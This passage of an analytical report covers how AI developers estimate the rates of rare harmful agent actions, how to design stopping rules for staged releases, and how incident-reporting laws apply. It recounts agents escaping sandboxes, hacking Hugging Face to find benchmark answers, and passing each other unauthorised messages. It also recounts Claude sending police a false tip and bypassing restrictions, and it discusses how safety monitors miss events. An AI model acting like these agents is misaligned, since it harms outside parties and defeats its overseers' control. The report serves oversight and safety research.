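Estimates of s vary widely, even for one product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With s = 0.83, 10,000 clean sessions are still consistent with a rate as high as 0.036%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a 128-scenario stress test in which the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. With s = 0.19, the upper limit rises to 0.16%, or nearly 16,000 events in ten million daily sessions.

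Both figures could be right, because the tests used different kinds of action. A developer needs to know s for the particular event it is worried about. Anthropic's sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out events that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of events than it did in the test.

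Planting known events avoids this problem. In a study Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89%. But this estimate of s covers only the kinds of command the researchers thought to plant.

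Making a monitor more sensitive also produces more false alarms. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a second, more careful stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

Even a 0.4% false alarm rate is high when harmful actions are rare. If 1,000 of ten million checked actions were harmful, the full classifier would catch about 830 of them and raise about 40,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may start dismissing real ones, which would lower s again. The paid testers showed a similar effect, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

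### Why the limit may not hold for the public

Suppose the trial's vetted users never trigger a harmful event, but 1% of public sessions come from people trying to misuse the model, who succeed 5% of the time. At ten million sessions a day, that is 5,000 harmful events a day, more than the apparent upper limit of 3,000 based on the trial. A larger trial with the same kind of user would not have revealed this misuse.

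Attackers also change their methods once they can try the model. The trick that Amazon's researchers used to get around Fable 5's safeguards became known within three days of launch, so a rate measured before launch can be out of date within a week.

Better scaffolds also raise the risk in ordinary use. If sessions averaged 50 actions during the trial and a new scaffold lets them run to 500, each session has ten times as many chances to go wrong. A developer can partly correct for this by counting events per action. But longer runs may also lead to new kinds of events that the trial sessions contain no information about.

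### Forecasting from near misses

The 3/n rule uses only the fact that nothing happened. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses how close each request came to producing a harmful answer. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth try. The paper defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a harmful answer. This probability is tiny for most requests, and much of the danger comes from the few requests where it is highest.

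Their method estimates this probability for up to 1,000 requests, fits a curve to the ten highest values, and extends the curve to a much larger number of requests. The curve can be written as

$$-\log Q(n)=A\,n^{-k}$$

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that about one request in n exceeds, and A and k are constants from the fit. It has the same shape as OpenAI's formula for predicting GPT-4's coding score, with the number of requests in place of compute.

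In an invented example, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. With Q as the threshold, −log Q is 9.2 in the first case and 4.6 in the second, so it halves when the number of requests grows tenfold. If that pattern continued to 100,000 requests, −log Q would fall to about 1.15, and the most dangerous request would get a harmful answer about 32% of the time. Trying each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have produced no harmful answers.

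Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the pretrained versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been far off. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure developers. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the requests.

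In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of a particular harmful sentence, which is quick to do. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword. In this test, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether some request would work more than half the time.

None of the tests involved coding agents, for which repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Estimating the probabilities for 1,000 tasks from 100 attempts each would take 100,000 full runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cut the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful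 answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an event. The paper applied this method to chat models with public weights, not to agents that work for hours.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. A forecast from one set of requests may therefore fail for people who phrase things differently. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts, or attackers who learn from their failures. They suggest applying their method to live use, where the developer could keep updating the forecast. The method suits a staged release because going from 10,000 sessions to a million is a hundredfold increase, which is within the thousandfold range they tested. But the next stage usually brings in new kinds of users as well as more users.

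### A forecast that OpenAI checked after release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a more direct method at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the team ran the same graders on real conversations with it. The team had improved the method after the release, but fixed its forecasts before looking at the results from those conversations.

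Across several releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold. Its estimates of the rates were less reliable, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. The worst estimate was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

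Williams and colleagues also worked out how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be without their noticing. The 3/n rule assumes that someone recognises the first event, but a single odd reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to dismiss as noise. They assumed they would notice a new type once it had appeared ten times, and allowed for up to ten new types. With about 700,000 replies, this gave a threshold of 0.00286%, or roughly 20/n instead of 3/n. At ten million replies a day, a new type just below that threshold would still occur nearly 290 times a day.

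### What developers watch in coding products

**Usage volume** supplies n, and the developer also needs it to enforce rate limits like those proposed for Codex. A sudden rise in one account's use may be a sign of misuse, or the customer may have automated a large job.

**Flagged requests** reflect the developer's caution as well as users' intentions. Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. It blocks many low-risk requests to be surer of stopping the dangerous ones. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, were passed to a weaker model. Anthropic's list of the classifiers with the lowest false-alarm rates in September 2026 covers biology, copying the model and AI development,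 but not hacking, the subject closest to coding. The number of flags can also change even if users' behavior doesn't. This happened when Anthropic's replacement classifier for Fable 5 began interrupting ordinary coding more often.

**Blocked agent actions** are closer to real harm because the agent has already tried to act. Examples from Anthropic's internal log include deleting shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction, and uploading an engineer's access token. But the count is hard to interpret because it can include false alarms. The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its auto mode sessions included a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. If a session has about 25 checked actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would produce about the same result even if no action were harmful.

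**Reverted code**, meaning changes that programmers later undo, could reveal bad work that no classifier flags. This evidence arrives late, and programmers undo code for many harmless reasons, so a developer would have to compare the revert rate with the rate for human-written code. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more changes, but it does not report how many of those changes they later undo.

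Privacy limits what monitoring can detect. A classifier can block an action without anyone reading the session, but someone usually has to read it to tell whether the block was right. When Anthropic looked for serious unintended harm in real coding sessions, it used only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. It found such harm in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those where users approved actions themselves, but these figures don't show the rate among all sessions. When Williams and colleagues forecast public use, they left out business customers, temporary chats and everyone using Codex, which is now the name of OpenAI's coding agent. People who plan to misuse a model are also unlikely to agree to share their data.

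Companies can see much more when their own staff use a model. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. None triggered the most serious alert, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. The monitor also caught everything that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging but again measures s only on events that people noticed.

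Internal use can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company had told it to post some results only on an internal channel, but the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped at that point. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. The pause couldn't undo the leak, because other people had already copied the method from the public post.

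### Writing a stopping rule before the stage begins

OpenAI mentions no number of incidents that it had agreed in advance would trigger the pause. Without such a rule, a company has to decide after the event, when customers depend on the model and it is tempting to call each incident an exception. Claude Code already has a small stopping rule. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking the user. A rule for a whole release stage could look like this invented one:

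| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes or publishes data outside the user's project without permission, and two reviewers confirm it |
| Count | Four events, or one that nobody can undo |
| Period | At least 14 days and 100,000 sessions, starting with the first session |
| Who acts | The safety lead on duty pauses access within an hour |

The event has to be specific enough that two people would usually agree on whether it happened. For attacks on a model's safeguards, a developer could use the draft severity scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return. It scores how much a trick adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Staff can raise the resulting level but not lower it, which is useful in a stopping rule because they can't explain away a bad result. The score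 also depends on what other tools can do at the time, so the developer should fix that comparison in the rule before the stage begins.

To choose the count, the developer needs one rate that it would accept and another that it would not. Suppose that one event in 100,000 sessions is acceptable, one in 10,000 is too many, and the monitor catches 80% of events. Over 100,000 sessions, the developer would then expect to detect 0.8 events at the acceptable rate and 8 at the higher one. If the events are independent, the chances of stopping are:

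| Stop after | If the rate is acceptable | If the rate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 event | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 events | 0.9% | 96% |
| 8 events | Under 0.01% | 55% |

Stopping after one event would interrupt more than half of acceptable releases, while waiting for eight would miss almost half of the bad ones. Four is a good compromise for repairable harm, but a single event should be enough to stop a release when the harm is permanent.

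The period has to include enough sessions as well as enough days. With only 20,000 sessions in the 14 days, the rule would stop a release with the higher rate just 8% of the time. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 from the 7th to the 21st day after its release, which skips the unusual first week. A stopping rule should count from the first session, because an event on the second day does as much harm as a later one. The developer also should not extend a stage until it happens to include 14 days without an event. In OpenAI's data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's release than from one model to the next.

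The person who acts needs the authority to pause access without asking the people responsible for sales, and a deputy for nights and weekends. The rule should also name who reports to the authorities when the law requires it. Restoring access should require new evidence. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Once access is restored, the count of clean sessions should restart from zero, because the earlier sessions ran under different safeguards.

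## Which incidents get reported, and do reports improve forecasts?

The public usually learns of an incident because the developer chose to disclose it. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California's reporting law did not apply, and OpenAI published the details itself. Such reports have led companies to find more incidents and correct at least one published risk estimate. But a forecaster also needs to know how many sessions the company checked, and neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice requires companies to report that number.

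### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how. The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

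Article 73 of the Act separately requires reporting for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duty therefore probably has little effect yet.

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which are any of the following:

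- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

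New York's RAISE Act has the same definition but a shorter deadline, set by the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, other serious harm | The four kinds of incident above | The same four |
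| Who reports | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
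| Internal use before release | Doubtful for a model used only in research | Yes | Yes |

California and New York both cover internal use, but their definition of a reportable incident excludes most of what goes wrong during it. If a model broke into a dozen companies but injured no one and caused less than a billion dollars of damage, the incident would not have to be reported. New York's shorter deadline won't help in such cases, because it applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

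### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well several models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it left off safeguards that its customers' versions have and relied on a sealed environment to contain the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to look for the test's answers. Nobody had told them to do this. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

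KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) gave preliminary findings that day and added a week later that the models had also used four accounts on other services. The full technical report came out on 26 August, along with a separate investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research.

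Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it went public faster than any of these laws would have required, but it took a long time to find out. In late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this behavior was. A legal deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident does little to get earlier warnings to the right people.

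Probably no law required a report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find that only the deception clause in California's definition could apply. The agents may have been deceiving OpenAI, or they may have just used every means available to solve the task. It is even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't answer such questions without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. Mission Local reports that a California official later told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

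The EU's five-day rule fits the case better because it covers cyberattacks that injure nobody. But according to HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, the EU's rules exempt models used only for research or testing before release. The research model fits that description. Sol was already available to some customers, so its smaller part in the attack may have fallen under the rule.

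### The pause and OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August. Fortune (2026) reports that the new safeguards would add an average of 20% to the computing cost of some parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, so it was probably only one reason for the pause. When the full report came out, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

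OpenAI also estimated what its usual safeguards would have done. In a test it built after the incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. The company said its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

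This is good evidence that the safeguards matter, but not that they would have prevented the incident. Mission Local puts the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700. A hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, which might have been enough, because agents that found a way out told the others how. The monitoring estimate also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors during the investigation. And an alert works only if someone acts on it, and that step failed after the observations in May. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

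The incident also showed that testers can be wrong to treat each run as a separate attempt by one agent, as they usually do. These agents shared discoveries across runs and divided up the work, so together they could do things that perhaps none of them could have done alone. A forecast based on single runs would have been too low, and the sharing may also have inflated some benchmark scores.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Such tasks help testers find a model's limits, but here they also pushed agents towards riskier behaviour.

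### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several less serious cases. Claude models had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

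In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model used the form to send a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene. Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

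Claude submitted the false tip on 18 July, but the police website marked it as spam and it never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

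A false tip would never meet a threshold based on deaths or billions of dollars, but it is still useful to a forecaster because it shows how a model behaves when its instructions leave a gap. Anthropic says that in most of the cases in its report, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. The agents at OpenAI did the same on a much larger scale.

### Internal use is the first stage

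A staged release would not have prevented either incident, because no customer was involved. The main model in the OpenAI incident was never going to reach customers. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, but it sent the tip while Anthropic was using it for an internal task. Both companies had put more effort into monitoring customers' use than into monitoring these tests.

A release plan has to treat internal use as its first stage, with a decision before it begins, a count of sessions and a rule for stopping. This stage is unusual because testers sometimes have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and they then need stronger containment and closer monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. For models like Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

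The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of these models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks while Anthropic was officially limiting it to selected organisations. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

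### What a report needs to contain

To correct a forecast, a reader has to know what the forecast got wrong. The model may have been more capable than expected, or it may have had a better scaffold, weaker safeguards or simply more chances to fail. A useful report therefore has to cover all of these:

| What a forecaster needs | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The model involved | Required | Not required |
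| The scaffold and tools | Only if they contributed to the incident | Not required |
| The safeguards in force | Only those that failed or that someone bypassed | Not required |
| The number of sessions checked | Not required | Not required |
| Near misses | Only if they seem connected to the incident | Not required |

California requires an incident report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. New York requires the same four items, but its new office can add more by regulation.

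The number of sessions is easy to overlook, but it can change the conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), a rate of one per 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one per 120 million.

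The first search covered only hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower because that search also included many kinds of work where a break-in was far less likely, not because Claude had become safer. Forecasts of the risk in hacking tests should use a figure closer to the first rate. Neither rate applies to customer use, which has safeguards that these tests left off.

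Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed and affected real people or organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The report also gives the test conditions (a hacking task, internet access and no cyber safeguards), so another tester can repeat the measurement on the next model and see whether the rate has changed.

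### Near misses, in aviation and in AI

The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses are useful because they are more common than serious incidents. Suppose there is one serious incident for every 200 near misses, and a company's near misses rise from 100 in one quarter to 400 in the next. The expected number of serious incidents rises from 0.5 to 2, but there is still a 14% chance that the second quarter has none. Someone who sees only the serious incidents could easily overlook a fourfold increase that is obvious from the near misses. This calculation assumes that the ratio stays the same, but it may change as models improve.

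OpenAI's investigation found a warning of this kind. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of their tools and sent each other unauthorised messages. OpenAI measured these increases only afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Tracking them during training would have given it reason to expect trouble in the July tests.

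A crash showed the aviation industry the value of reporting near misses. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board. Two years after the crash, the US set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA instead of the aviation regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days.

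These reports help investigators find causes, but they can't show how common a problem is, because pilots choose whether to file them. Airlines can get rates from the data that aircraft record on every flight. AI developers also need both reports that staff can file without being punished and automatic counts from all sessions. AI companies seem to learn from each other's reports. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta checked their own tests and soon disclosed breaches too, according to DIGIT. Outside review also helped, since Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth case while preparing material for METR.

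Public databases of AI incidents contain much less detail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news articles. Its summary, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), includes the company, the two-week pause and the move to stricter monitoring, but not which model carried out the attack, which safeguards were off or how many runs there were. It mentions Astra only as one of the models whose development OpenAI paused, so a hurried reader could wrongly blame Astra for the attack.

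A database like this is useful for finding cases, but not for estimating trends. If the number of entries doubles in a year, models may have become more dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested. The false tip was in a police website's records for 81 days before any journalist could have written about it.

### Attackers, lawsuits and too many reports

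Disclosure could help attackers, since a description of how agents got out of a test environment could show someone else how to do the same. But forecasters rarely need those details. A developer can report the model, the safeguards and the number of sessions, which reveal little about a particular flaw, and publish the rest after the flaw is fixed. Anthropic named none of the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked not to be named. OpenAI told the maker of the flawed software before describing the incident in full.

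Confidential reports to a government are another option, but only the government's forecasts benefit from them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymous summary once a year, starting in 2027. A yearly summary is slow for an industry where new models appear every few months. And since the Hugging Face incident did not qualify as a critical safety incident, the summary may not include it.

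Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them in court. The European Commission does not consider reporting an incident an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Disclosure can also draw scrutiny that a company would avoid by never looking for incidents. After Anthropic disclosed its first three cases, a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions the company had not fully answered, including which models and what period its search covered.

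Those were reasonable questions, and a standard form would have answered several of them in advance. Requiring every developer to report would also remove some of the advantage of staying quiet. Aviation's waiver goes further by rewarding people who report. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for faults that developers find and report promptly, while still letting victims sue for any harm.

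The last worry is that regulators would receive too many reports to read. This would happen if developers forwarded every alert, since most alerts from a sensitive monitor are false. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice when an incident is urgent, a fuller report afterwards, and periodic reports for most other events. In California, the periodic reports could be added to an existing filing, since large developers must already send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers could add the number of near misses and the number of sessions checked in a few lines, and after a year the state would have four sets of figures to compare.
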